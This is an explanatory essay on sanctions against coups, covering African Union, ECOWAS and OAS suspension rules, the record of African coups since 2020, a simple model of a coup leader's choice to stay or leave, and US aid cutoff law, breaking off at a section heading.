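# International and Regional Sanctions Against Coups and Their Record of Reversal

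## What counts as undoing a coup, and how outside pressure is meant to work

A coup is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting head of government. For much of the twentieth century, other states let most coups stand. The political scientist Jonathan Powell says in *Coups in Africa*, a data feature by the US broadcaster Voice of America, that during the Cold War there was in effect an unwritten rule that whoever controlled the capital got recognition. Since then, governments and regional bodies have developed penalties for coups. They suspend a country from an organisation, which bars its government from meetings and decisions but leaves the country a member. They also cut aid, close borders, freeze money and occasionally send troops. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has gone further than any other regional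 bloc.

Whether any of this works depends heavily on what one counts as working.

### Coups, self-coups and what can follow them

The definition above follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), the paper behind the most widely used list of coups. The word "overt" excludes plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. The requirement that the perpetrators belong to the state excludes rebels, crowds and foreign armies, so Tanzania's removal of the Ugandan ruler Idi Amin in 1979 was not a coup. The 1953 overthrow of Iran's government was a coup, despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out. A coup does not have to involve any deaths. A clear recent example is Gabon in August 2023, where General Brice Oligui Nguema put President Ali Bongo under house arrest after a disputed election.

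In a self-coup, a leader who came to office lawfully acts illegally to stay in power or escape constitutional limits. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent elite troops to occupy key institutions. The episode lasted a few hours, and GIGA (2025), a German research institute, classes it as a self-coup. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Powell and Thyne leave self-coups out of their list because nobody is trying to unseat the executive. The African Union's legal category, "unconstitutional change of government", is wider than either term because it covers both coups and an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing an election.

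A coup is consolidated once the new rulers control the armed forces, the capital and the state, and organised resistance inside the state has ended. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a playbook for US officials by the New York think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, lists Gabon's coup as consolidated and Myanmar's as still contested. Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, and the civilians it deposed then joined armed resistance groups.

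Two further terms describe how a coup can end. In a reversal, the lawful government returns to office or the lawful winner of the election takes office, as happened in the Gambia in 2017. In a transition, the coup stands, and its leaders later hold elections or hand over power on agreed terms. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, the officers held elections and barred members of the military from running, but the president they had removed did not return to office.

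### How many coups there have been

Using Powell and Thyne's data, VOA counted 492 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 3 October 2023, of which 245 succeeded and 247 failed. Africa had 220 of the attempts and Latin America had 146.

The count has since risen. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) lists 111 successful coups in Africa by the end of 2025 and 112 "attempts". The second figure almost certainly means failed coups, because VOA had counted 109 successes and 111 failures there, and in late 2025 soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and tried but failed in Benin. Powell and Thyne's dataset page then added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. The worldwide total is now at least 496, but the page announces "substantial revisions" in the coming weeks, so that figure is provisional.

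The long-run trend is downward. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts the world at around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year from 2010. People often date the fall to the end of the Cold War, around 1990. For Africa that is about ten years too early, as VOA's figures by decade make clear:

| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successful | Success rate |
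|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 1960–1969 | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| 1970–1979 | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 1980–1989 | 39 | 22 | 56% |
| 1990–1999 | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| 2000–2009 | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 2010–2019 | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| 2020–Oct 2023 | 14 | 9 | 64% |

Coup attempts in Africa did not fall in the 1990s, though fewer of them succeeded. They averaged 3.9 a year in that decade and 1.7 in the 2010s, then rose to about 3.7 a year between 2020 and October 2023. The rate has since eased. Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, count 11 successful and 5 failed coups in Africa from 2020 to December 2025, or roughly 2.7 a year. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Naunihal Singh (2022) thought a return to Cold War levels unlikely even though norms against coups had weakened, and the numbers so far support that view.

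All coup totals depend on how a coup is defined. When Powell and Thyne built their list, they checked 1,259 doubtful entries from fourteen earlier datasets and rejected about 800. Some were rebel offensives or street protests, and for 171 they found no evidence that the event had happened.

These data don't give a rate of reversal. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Powell told VOA that when outsiders have managed to reverse a coup, it has usually happened within a week or so. Most reversals must therefore be among the 247 failures, which also include attempts that would have collapsed anyway. The Benin coup of December 2025, which the Council on Foreign Relations lists as reversed, lasted less than a day. Haiti's junta of 1991 ruled for three years before the elected president returned,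 so that coup counts as a success under the seven-day test.

### Reversal, elections and deterrence

The 2020 coup in Mali shows that pressure can advance one aim without achieving another. On 18 August officers detained President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, who resigned on television around midnight. ECOWAS suspended Mali and moved to shut its borders, and the United States suspended military aid. According to *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023), domestic and international pressure extracted promises of a return to civilian rule but did not put Keïta back in office. ECOWAS first insisted on a one-year transition, then accepted eighteen months, and lifted its sanctions in October once a nominally civilian interim government was in place. In May 2021 the coup's leader, Colonel Assimi Goïta, overthrew that government too.

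A promised election is easier to obtain than a reversal because the coup leaders give up less. They keep power in the meantime, can bargain over their own safety, and may be able to stand for office themselves. An election is also easier to fake than a reversal. In Gabon, the junta leader appointed loyalists to oversee the drafting of a new constitution, left the army and won the presidency with more than 90% of the vote. Yekple and Mitkov cite a finding that between 2002 and 2020 the median coup leader in Africa handed over power after 22 days. They write that, of the coups from 2020 to 2025, those in Chad and Gabon led to elections that entrenched the men who had seized power, and none of the others had restored civilian rule.

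Deterrence is aimed at officers who have not yet attempted a coup, so a penalty that fails to reverse one coup may still discourage others. Chin and Kirkpatrick report that scholars credited sanctions and non-recognition with part of the decline in African coups after the Cold War. Ben Hammou and Powell argue that the opposite is now happening, with muted reactions to the coups in Zimbabwe in 2017 and Chad in 2021 encouraging would-be plotters. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Their main historical case is the copying of Egypt's 1952 coup, but the first successful imitation, in Iraq, came six years later. They also concede that cross-national research has found little firm evidence that one coup makes another more likely.

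The aims can also conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations advises isolating coup leaders while reversal is still possible and negotiating with them once it is not. If an amnesty persuades one junta to give up power, future plotters may conclude that a coup carries little risk.

### How pressure could dislodge a leader

Outsiders can try to reverse a coup in three ways. They can make leaving look better to the coup leader than staying, get the leader's supporters to defect, or remove the leader by force.

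Most sanctions are meant to change the leader's calculation. Targeted sanctions are travel bans, asset freezes and similar measures against named people or bodies. Broad sanctions hit a whole economy through border closures, trade bans or frozen state accounts. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the research as favouring targeted sanctions, provided they form part of a wider diplomatic effort, because broad ones harm and anger the population. But an asset freeze gives leverage only over someone with assets in the international financial system, which leaders in coup-prone countries rarely have. Broad sanctions do cause hardship, but mostly for people who had no part in the coup, and the junta can then blame foreigners for it, as Niger's did in 2023.

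Defection matters because no one can seize a state alone. Prime Minister Mamadou Dia of Senegal tried in 1962 and failed because he lacked support in the army. When President Pedro Castillo of Peru tried to dissolve Congress in 2022, the vice president, key ministers, the courts and the military refused to cooperate, and he was arrested within hours. Outsiders did not decide either case, but they can influence the expectations of officers who are still waiting to see who wins. They can refuse to recognise the new rulers, continue to treat the ousted leader as president, and talk to soldiers they know from training programmes. Broad sanctions may also encourage defection if traders and civil servants lose enough to turn against the junta, but such measures may equally rally people behind it.

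Force does not require the coup leader's consent, but it is the most dangerous option. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a failed operation to reverse a coup as often the worst outcome. It concludes from past cases that a military threat works only when backed by action, often with ground troops. A request for help from the lawful leader makes the intervention look less like an invasion. Force can also change a coup leader's calculations, since one who expects to lose a fight may leave before it starts.

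### The leader's choice as an inequality

The leader's calculation fits on one line. The leader stays if

V − c(1 − a) − rL > E

V is the value of holding power, c is the cost that outsiders impose, and a is the share of that cost offset by an alternative patron, a foreign state that replaces the money, arms or recognition others have withdrawn. The chance of removal by force is r, and L is the loss if that happens. Because V appears in full on the left, L has to include the loss of office as well as any imprisonment or death. E is the exit offer, meaning the exile, amnesty or guarantees available to a leader who gives up power.

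With the invented values V = 100, c = 40, a = 0.5, r = 0.1, L = 200 and E = 30, sanctions reduce the value of staying by 20 after the patron's help, and the risk of removal reduces it by another 20. Staying is worth 60 and leaving is worth 30, so the leader stays. If r rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the risk of removal reduces the value of staying by 100. Staying is then worth −20, so the leader goes. Staying and leaving are worth the same at r = 0.25.

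With r held at 0.1, sanctions alone would have the same effect only if the cost reaching the leader exceeded 50. If the patron covers half the cost, c must exceed 100, which is more than the office is worth. If the patron covers nine tenths, c must exceed 500. If the patron covers everything, sanctions of any size are useless, but the threat of force can still work because the tipping point for r rises only to 0.35.

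The threat of prosecution can undermine an exit offer. Suppose foreign prosecutors threaten the leader with a trial that would add 50 to L. At r = 0.1, this lowers the value of staying by only 5. But if the leader would face the same trial after resigning, it also lowers E by 50, giving the leader far more reason to stay. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many coup leaders see only two choices, tightening their grip or facing jail or death. Some constitutions prescribe those punishments. Immunity would make it easier for coup leaders to leave, but granting it may violate the constitution or regional charter that outsiders are trying to uphold.

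The inequality treats the junta as one person, but juntas can split. On 29 August 2026, three years after Niger's coup, soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta across the capital for several hours. Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), traces the attempt to frontline troops who bear the losses of a war against jihadists but have little say in how it is fought. A year earlier, a garrison had mutinied over supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Even a consolidated regime can therefore divide, but sanctions were not the grievance here, and a split in the ranks need not help the lawful government. In Burkina Faso in 2022, one officer seized power and another overthrew him within eight months, but the elected president did not return to office.

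The variables are also not independent. After the August attempt, Russia announced that its Africa Corps had helped to repel it, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026). A patron with troops in the country lowers r as well as raising a. Foreign pressure can even raise V if defying it makes the leader popular. Over time, r tends to fall because a leader who has had months to purge the army is harder to remove than one who has just taken power.

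The leader's decision depends on the leader's own estimate of r, and outsiders have a strong incentive to bluff by sounding more willing to fight than they are. A leader who has seen earlier threats come to nothing will lower that estimate. The leader may also doubt that the exit offer will be honoured, since a leader who has stepped down no longer commands the soldiers who could have enforced it.

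## Treaty rules against coups and suspension from regional bodies

Governments can try to make their threats against coups more believable by fixing a penalty in a treaty or law before any coup happens, so that it does not depend on a new political decision. This is called a precommitted response. Between 2000 and 2007, governments in Africa and the Americas adopted five texts that set out such penalties. The main penalty in all five is suspension. The texts differ mostly in who has to agree to a suspension and how a suspended country gets back in.

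### The five texts

African heads of state adopted the *Lome Declaration* (2000) in Lomé, Togo, in July 2000, at a meeting of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), the predecessor of today's African Union (AU). The declaration lists four unconstitutional changes of government: a military coup against an elected government, the replacement of such a government by mercenaries, its replacement by rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election.

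The response then follows a timetable. The organisation's chairman and secretary-general condemn the takeover at once. The Central Organ, the OAU's committee for handling conflicts, meets urgently and gives the new rulers up to six months to restore constitutional order. During that time, their government does not take part in the main policy meetings, though the country still owes its contributions. If the rulers have not restored constitutional order within six months, limited sanctions follow, such as visa denials and trade restrictions. The steps are detailed, but the document is a political declaration rather than a treaty, and it uses "should" for almost every step.

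The same summit adopted the Constitutive Act of the African Union (2000), which came into force in May 2001. Article 30, a single sentence, bars governments that "come to power through unconstitutional means" from taking part in the Union's activities. It applies even if the ousted government was unelected, a case the Lomé list leaves out. It provides no grace period, requires no vote, and does not specify who judges the case or when the exclusion ends. On paper it is the most automatic of the five rules, but it has a large gap because a president who refuses to leave after losing an election, or who carries out a self-coup, originally came to power lawfully.

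ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) closes that gap in principle by declaring "zero tolerance for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means". It also bars serving members of the armed forces from running for office, although they can run if they resign first.

The protocol's penalties are much softer than its principle. Under Article 45, ECOWAS "may" impose sanctions when democracy "is abruptly brought to an end" or when a state commits massive human rights violations. Sanctions are not automatic. The heads of state decide on them, with no deadline, and can refuse to support the country's candidates for international posts, refuse to hold meetings there, or suspend it from decision-making bodies. The word "abruptly" also makes the article hard to use against a leader who dismantles democracy slowly. These three steps do not include the economic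 sanctions that ECOWAS later became known for. *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions*, an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, a think tank, traces the aims of those sanctions to a separate supplementary act.

The Organization of American States (OAS) adopted its Inter-American Democratic Charter in 2001. The charter covers both an unconstitutional *interruption* of the democratic order, such as a coup, and an unconstitutional *alteration* of the constitutional regime that seriously impairs that order, which is closer to a self-coup. Article 19 calls either one an "insurmountable obstacle" to the government's participation in the organisation, which, read alone, seems to make exclusion automatic.

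Under the Inter-American Democratic Charter, any member state or the secretary general of the Organization of American States may ask the Permanent Council to assess a country's situation, and the council may then try diplomacy. If diplomacy fails or the case is urgent, the council must call a special session of the General Assembly, the only body that can suspend the country. Suspension requires the assembly to find that an interruption of the democratic order has occurred and that diplomacy has failed, and two thirds of the member states must vote in favour. Lifting the suspension also takes a two-thirds vote. The article on suspension mentions interruptions but not alterations, so it is doubtful whether it covers a leader who dismantles the constitution from within. The organisation also needs the government's consent to send a visit early in a crisis, and a president who is planning a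 self-coup has good reason to refuse.

The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* is the most detailed of the five. African leaders adopted it in January 2007, and it came into force in February 2012. It binds only the states that have ratified it. It repeats the four Lomé cases and adds a fifth, any change to a constitution or law that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". The Peace and Security Council, made up of fifteen member states and meeting in Addis Ababa, decides on suspension. When the council observes an unconstitutional change and finds that diplomacy has failed, it "shall" suspend the country with immediate effect, without a vote of the full membership. The AU's assembly of heads of state may add economic penalties. The council must lift the sanctions once "the situation that led to the suspension is resolved", but the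 charter does not define what would resolve it.

Other clauses target the people who carried out the coup. Article 25(4) bars them from standing in the elections that restore democratic order and from holding any position of responsibility in their country's political institutions. They may also face trial before an AU court. Ratifying states must not shelter them, and must either bring them to justice or take steps to extradite them.

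In the inequality from the previous section, these clauses have opposite effects on a coup leader's incentive to leave. The ban on standing for election lowers V, the value of holding power, because the leader can no longer seize power and then become the lawful president. This makes leaving more attractive. The ban on sanctuary lowers E, the exit offer, because no ratifying state may host the leader in exile, and so gives the leader a reason to stay.

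### Near-automatic suspension in Africa, a vote in the Americas

On 25 October 2021, soldiers in Sudan arrested leading civilian politicians, shut down the internet and announced that they had dissolved the transitional government. The African Union (AU) Peace and Security Council met the next day and suspended Sudan. *The Continental Voice* (Hellquist, 2021, Verfassungsblog) counts this as the AU's 22nd suspension over an unconstitutional change of government and ranks the AU as the regional organisation most active in sanctioning its own members. *A ruler's shield?* (Odinkalu, 2025) gives a lower count, citing an AU report in which the organisation had declared only fourteen unconstitutional changes since 2002.

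The council acted within a day, before diplomacy had time to fail, which is faster than the wording of the 2007 charter requires. That speed has become normal, and Hellquist thinks even coup leaders probably expect a suspension. Omorogbe (2011), in *A club of incumbents?*, found that in the early years the AU consistently refused to recognise governments installed by coups, even when they had public and political support at home.

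In the OAS, states that want to suspend a member must assemble a two-thirds majority each time. They can do this quickly when a coup is blatant, as they did within about a week in Honduras in 2009, but a hesitant minority can block them. In the AU, by contrast, a government that wants to spare a coup leader must persuade the council to depart from its usual practice of suspension.

The African Union suspends member states almost automatically after a coup, but there are exceptions. Zimbabwe avoided suspension after its army forced out Robert Mugabe in 2017, as did Chad in 2021. ISS Africa criticises the AU Peace and Security Council for hesitating over Niger in 2023, when Article 30 of the AU's Constitutive Act required immediate action.

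Suspension places little burden on the states that impose it, which helps explain why they use it so readily. It also places a fairly light burden on the junta, which loses its seat at meetings but keeps diplomatic contact under the AU's 2007 charter. Since April 2023, the AU's Peace and Security Council has held informal talks with suspended governments, mostly between ambassadors in Addis Ababa. According to ISS Africa's *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?*, the eighteenth round took place on 27 February 2026. Diplomats told the institute that the talks helped them follow each transition's progress and obstacles. But Mali and Burkina Faso still postponed elections they had scheduled jointly with the AU, and some juntas refused to let AU officials into the country. The institute attributes this to the AU's lack of coercive measures to back the talks.

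### Sudan from coup to readmission

Sudan had already been suspended and readmitted once, in 2019. That April, after mass protests, the army removed Omar al-Bashir, who had taken power in a coup thirty years earlier. Hellquist recounts that the Peace and Security Council called for a civilian-led transitional authority rather than Bashir's return. It held off suspension, giving the generals first 15 days and then 60 to hand over power. In June, security forces massacred more than a hundred civilian protesters. With no handover in sight, the council suspended Sudan. It readmitted the country in September, after the generals and the civilian opposition agreed to share power.

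That suspension lasted about three months and helped bring about a transition. The AU never aimed to reverse the coup, and restoring Bashir would have made little sense. The problem was the standard for readmission. According to Hellquist, the AU usually lifts a suspension once the soldiers have freed detained leaders and a civilian-led authority is in place. Officers can meet that standard while keeping command of the army and a share of the government.

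Sudan's officers did this, and in October 2021 they removed the civilians. According to the African Network of Constitutional Lawyers, the AU made the "effective restoration" of the civilian-led authority its condition for lifting the second suspension. Prime Minister Abdalla Hamdok returned to office that November under a deal with the coup leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, but resigned about six weeks later, and war followed in 2023.

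Saeed and Weldemariam (2026) argue in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* that Sudan's second suspension also limited the AU's ability to deal directly with the people whose agreement any peace would need. The AU refused to recognise Sudan's rulers and worked with them through indirect channels instead.

Mali followed the same course more quickly. The AU readmitted it in October 2020, under the interim government that Colonel Goïta overthrew seven months later. In both countries, the AU accepted power-sharing as sufficient for readmission, and officers who were part of the arrangement later ended it.

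### The record since 2020

The table covers the nine African countries where soldiers took power between 2020 and 2025, in eleven coups.

| Country | AU suspension | What followed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August to October 2020; again from June 2021 | The junta postponed elections it had agreed with the AU | Suspended; relations with the AU deadlocked in July 2026 |
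| Chad | None | The junta's leader, Mahamat Déby, won the 2024 presidential election | Never lost its seat |
| Guinea | September 2021 | The coup leader, Mamadi Doumbouya, won the December 2025 election | Readmitted on 22 January 2026 |
| Sudan | October 2021 | The civilian prime minister returned briefly, then resigned; war from 2023 | Suspended |
| Burkina Faso | January 2022 | A second coup in September 2022; elections postponed | Suspended |
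| Niger | August 2023 | The junta survived a coup attempt in August 2026 | Suspended |
| Gabon | August 2023 | The coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema, won the April 2025 election | Readmitted in 2025 |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | Colonel Michael Randrianirina became president | Suspended |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Elections due in December 2026 put off until November 2028 | Suspended; the junta still rules |

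In December 2025, seven of eight suspensions were still in force, according to *Coup d’état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies* (Dersso and Shewadeg, 2025). Guinea was readmitted a month later, which left six. The latest confirmation that Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Madagascar were still suspended dates from the first half of 2026, when ISS Africa named only Gabon and Guinea as having regained their full rights. The chair of the AU's executive commission arrived in Mali on 12 July 2026 for what El Assal (2026), in *Union africaine : Mahmoud Ali Youssouf au Mali pour une mission*, called a last-chance mission.

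No deposed president in the table returned to office. The table excludes coups that outsiders reversed within days, but suspension never removed officers who held power for longer than that.

### How the ban on coup leaders as candidates gave way

Article 25(4) was meant to ensure that elections after a coup put someone new in power, by barring the officers who had seized it from standing. Dersso and Shewadeg of Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Peace and Security Council, describe legitimate power as the most cherished prize of a coup and say that the article removed it.

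The first case was Chad, where President Idriss Déby died in April 2021. The constitution gave the interim presidency to the head of the National Assembly, but a military council suspended the constitution and installed Déby's son Mahamat. The African Union (AU) Peace and Security Council did not class this as an unconstitutional change of government. Chad's army was a leading partner in the region's wars against jihadists, and the AU put stability first. It decided, however, that members of the military council should not stand for election. Mahamat Déby stood in 2024 and won, and the AU did not enforce its decision.

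The AU at first followed its rules in Gabon. It suspended the country in August 2023, as did the Central African regional bloc. After General Nguema won the presidential election of 12 April 2025, the AU lifted the suspension without acknowledging any breach of Article 25(4).

The process took longer in Guinea. Doumbouya seized power in September 2021 from Alpha Condé, an elected president who had used a 2020 referendum to reset his term limit. The AU suspended the country, and the junta repeatedly moved the date for a return to civilian rule. In a September 2025 referendum, voters approved a new constitution that let members of the junta stand for office and lengthened the presidential term. Doumbouya won the election in December and took the oath on 17 January 2026. Five days later, Saeed and Weldemariam report, the Peace and Security Council congratulated him and lifted the suspension.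 Dersso and Shewadeg had written in December that the AU could hardly block in Guinea what it had allowed in Chad and Gabon.

By July, Guinean president Mamadi Doumbouya was attending the ECOWAS summit in Freetown, where he told fellow heads of state that the region had too often turned to sanctions first when they should be a last resort (Kossonou, 2026, *Cédéao : Mamadi Doumbouya estime que «les sanctions ne sont pas la solution»*).

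An earlier breach occurred in Egypt, where Abdel Fattah el-Sisi led the 2013 coup and won the presidency the following year. The AU readmitted Egypt soon afterwards. In 2022, ISS Africa's *The AU prepares to wield the stick with more rigorous sanctions* already criticised the fact that many coup-makers had re-entered government despite the charter.

The AU's ban on coup leaders running for office is weak partly because national electoral bodies and courts decide who can run, under rules that the junta may have written, as in Guinea. The AU's remaining option is to refuse to readmit the country after the vote, but it gains very little by doing so. The winner will not resign, and the AU would lose a member for as long as the president stays in office. The AU therefore has good reason to threaten permanent exclusion before the vote and drop the threat afterwards, and officers can work this out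 in advance. Penalties imposed before the vote, such as refusing to fund or observe an election in which the coup leader is a candidate, would avoid some of this problem.

### Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau

The two coups of late 2025 tested the AU's rules in unusual circumstances. In Madagascar, young people had protested for weeks over economic hardship and bad government. In October an elite army unit, CAPSAT, sided with them and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The High Constitutional Court declared the presidency vacant and transferred authority to Colonel Randrianirina, who took the oath before it. The AU suspended Madagascar despite the protesters' support for the takeover and the court's ruling. The Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc, declined to suspend it. Saeed and Weldemariam take the split as evidence that African institutions no longer agree on what a coup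 is. That seems too strong a conclusion from one disagreement, since regional blocs have their own rules and interests. But a junta can now point to one African body that did not punish it.

Guinea-Bissau voted on 23 November 2025. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and the main challenger, Fernando Dias, both claimed victory. On 26 November, before officials announced the results, the army deposed Embaló and stopped the count. Dersso and Shewadeg believe that Embaló arranged the coup to avoid losing. If so, it was closer to a self-coup than an ordinary coup, and reinstating him would have rewarded him for it. A true reversal would have meant installing the winner of the election, which was impossible while the results were unpublished.

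The AU suspended Guinea-Bissau immediately, and ECOWAS asked for a transition timetable. According to Ndao, in allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), the junta flatly refused at first, then set elections for 6 December 2026. The new head of state, General Horta Inta-a, had promised a one-year transition. allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau: Un an après le putsch* (2026) reports repression of political parties during that year. On 26 November 2026, the anniversary of the coup, Inta-a signed a decree moving the elections to 26 November 2028, on the ground that the technical, material and financial conditions for a credible vote were missing. A month earlier, the prime minister had ruled out a December vote without offering another date, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026).

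Outside pressure did get a date out of the junta in Guinea-Bissau. It could not get the junta to keep it.

### Whether coups pay again, and whether the AU is consistent

Dersso and Shewadeg argue that the AU and the regional bodies have unintentionally made coups rewarding again. Coup leaders can expect recognition if they hold an election on an acceptable timetable, and officers who expect such leniency have more reason to attempt a coup. They also call the AU's enforcement selective.

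Tomohiro Hosoi's *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d’État* (2025) takes a more favourable view. It examines coups since 2007 and concludes that the AU's decisions are more systematic than critics suppose, following member states' political interests and a principle of civilian control. The AU rarely sanctioned "non-pure military coups", and it lifted sanctions only after a civilian-led transition or elections. On this account, the AU is largely consistent in opposing military rule.

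Events since Hosoi's article appeared in September 2025 offer a small test of its finding, because they could not have shaped it. The AU suspended Guinea-Bissau after a military takeover and readmitted Guinea after its junta held an election, and both decisions fit the finding. Madagascar fits less well. Crowds were in the streets and a court ruling supported the transfer of power, so it was hardly a pure military coup, yet the AU suspended the country at once. Hosoi claims only that such cases rarely led to sanctions, so one exception does not refute the finding.

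The older cases in the table also support it. The AU suspended eight of the nine countries, and each time it lifted a suspension (Mali in 2020, Gabon in 2025 and Guinea in 2026), a civilian-led transition or an election had come first. The AU did not suspend Chad, which is harder to explain. After Idriss Déby died, officers suspended the constitution and ran the country, which a principle of civilian control should rule out. One could call this a non-pure coup because Déby was not overthrown, but if the term covers Chad, it can probably cover any exception the AU wants to make.

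But the AU can be consistent in this way even if coups benefit the people who stage them. Its conduct best fits a rule that a suspended country returns once civilians formally lead it or voters have chosen a president, even if that president is the officer who seized power. Officers can recognize this rule and plan around it. Gabon's suspension lasted less than two years, and Guinea's a little over four. Hosoi's evidence shows that the AU is predictable, but on Dersso and Shewadeg's argument, the problem is what it predictably accepts.

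The table alone is not enough to support their claim, though. In three of the nine countries, voters formally elected a coup leader and the AU accepted him. The other juntas stayed suspended, and several showed no hurry to end their suspension. If recognition had been their main aim, the rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso could have held elections they were sure to win, as Gabon's did. They postponed their elections instead. They appear to have valued power at home even without a seat at the AU, which suggests that Article 25(4), even if the AU had enforced it strictly, would have mattered to only some of these officers.

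The timing is also weak evidence that the AU's leniency towards Chad encouraged other coups. Mali's coup of August 2020 came before it. Most of the others came after it, but so did other developments that may have contributed, including worsening wars in the Sahel. The evidence here is as thin as it was for Ben Hammou and Powell's version of the argument.

Successful coups in Africa were already becoming rarer in the 1990s, before the AU existed, so its zero-tolerance policy cannot explain all of the long decline that ISS Africa attributes to it. Rules against coups may have contributed to the further fall after 2000, but the same rules were in force when coups became more common again in the 2020s.

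### Elected leaders who abolish term limits

Critics also object that the AU punishes soldiers but spares presidents. Leaders who amend the constitution to stay beyond their last permitted term seldom face any penalty, though they may do more lasting damage to elections than a short-lived junta.

The critics are largely right. ISS Africa lists constitutional changes over which the AU kept silent, including those in Côte d'Ivoire in 2016, Guinea in 2020 and the Central African Republic in 2023. The AU's own texts gave it grounds to act. Under an AU framework on unconstitutional changes of government, leaders must not manipulate constitutions to hold on to power against the people's will, and the fifth trigger in the 2007 charter seems to have been written for such cases. Deya (2025), in *Reflecting on 25 years of the AU*, finds that the AU has struggled to confront manipulation by incumbents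 as vigorously as it confronts military coups.

Odinkalu thinks this betrays the original bargain behind the African norm, which in his view combined three commitments: credible elections, term limits, and protection for governments with a legitimate mandate. Leaders have kept the protection and neglected the other two, so a norm against authoritarian rule now protects rulers. He cites surveys by Afrobarometer, a polling network, which show that Africans have become less confident in elections and more open to military rule, and that support for term limits is higher still. People may welcome a coup if they see no lawful way to remove a president.

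Heads of state don't apply the fifth trigger, constitutional manipulation, partly because it could be used against many of them, whereas a rule against coups protects every sitting leader. Hellquist draws on research into this "shadow of the future", in which governments write and apply regional sanctions knowing that they could one day be the target.

Another, more respectable reason is that amendments are harder to judge than coups. A coup happens on a clear date, and soldiers usually announce it in a broadcast. An amendment may have passed through parliament, a court and a referendum. It may be entirely legal, in which case it is not a self-coup, and someone has to judge whether it still infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". Amani Africa's *Is the AU addressing the challenges to effective enforcement of its norm* identifies the lack of any criteria or procedure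 for making that judgement as a major gap. The AU could suspend Sudan within a day because there was little to argue about. Every amendment would prompt argument, and the AU's procedure would become more like that of the OAS.

Despite this trade-off, treaties can prohibit some abuses that are simple to test for. The ECOWAS protocol, for example, forbids substantial changes to electoral law in the last six months before a vote unless a majority of political actors consent, and the timing is easy to check. Governments could write a comparable rule that no amendment to term limits may benefit the president in office when it passes. This rule would have covered Condé's referendum in Guinea without requiring the AU to judge the quality of a country's democracy, but a majority of presidents would still have to adopt it.

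It is less clear how many coups such a rule would prevent. Guinea is the best case for it, since Condé's extra term set off widespread unrest and the army overthrew him the following year. The 2023 coup in Niger is a case against it, because soldiers overthrew Mohamed Bazoum, an elected president in his first term whose predecessor had left office on time.

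## Aid cutoffs required by law

Suspension excludes a junta from meetings, while an aid cutoff also deprives it of money, training or equipment that it must then find elsewhere. Any donor can choose to stop aid, but donors often have reasons to keep working with whoever is in charge, and coup leaders know this. In the 1980s the US Congress tried to make the cutoff mandatory by writing it into the annual law that funds foreign aid. The clause, now Section 7008, has lasted four decades, but US officials have found several ways to avoid applying it.

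### What the clause prohibits

Section 7008 forbids spending "to finance directly any assistance to the government" of a country after certain coups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the ban applies only if the military overthrew the government or played a decisive role in its overthrow, and the deposed leader was "duly elected", a term the law does not define.

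Both tests leave gaps. The clause does not apply when a president carries out a self-coup, because nobody is deposed, or when soldiers overthrow an unelected ruler. After Sudan's coup of October 2021, the State Department called it a "military takeover". In *The Complexities of Calling a Coup a Coup* (2022), Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, argues that the department had probably concluded that the civilian leaders were not duly elected. The question made no practical difference in Sudan, because the restriction had applied since Omar al-Bashir's coup of 1989 and no elected government had taken office since.

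The ban covers bilateral economic aid, international security aid, multilateral aid, and export and investment aid. Within those categories it applies only to aid to the government itself, so a charity can keep running clinics with US money. Aid for elections and democratic transitions is exempt. Congress has also overridden the ban for some spending by approving it "notwithstanding" other laws. This spending includes humanitarian and some health aid, antiterrorism and counternarcotics work, education, debt restructuring, and certain aid to named countries such as Egypt.

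Few of these ways around the cutoff apply to military aid. It goes to the government and cannot be rerouted through charities, and Harrison notes that Congress has generally not given it a "notwithstanding" exemption. Section 7008 does not mention the Defense Department's separate budget, but the law authorising the department's main programme for training and equipping foreign forces bars any assistance that another law prohibits. A finding under Section 7008 therefore normally stops that programme too.

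The cutoff therefore mainly affects the institution that carried out the coup, so it is better targeted than a border closure. But a rival supplier can replace the lost weapons and training. In terms of the leader's choice set out earlier, c may be small and a may be large.

### From El Salvador to Gabon

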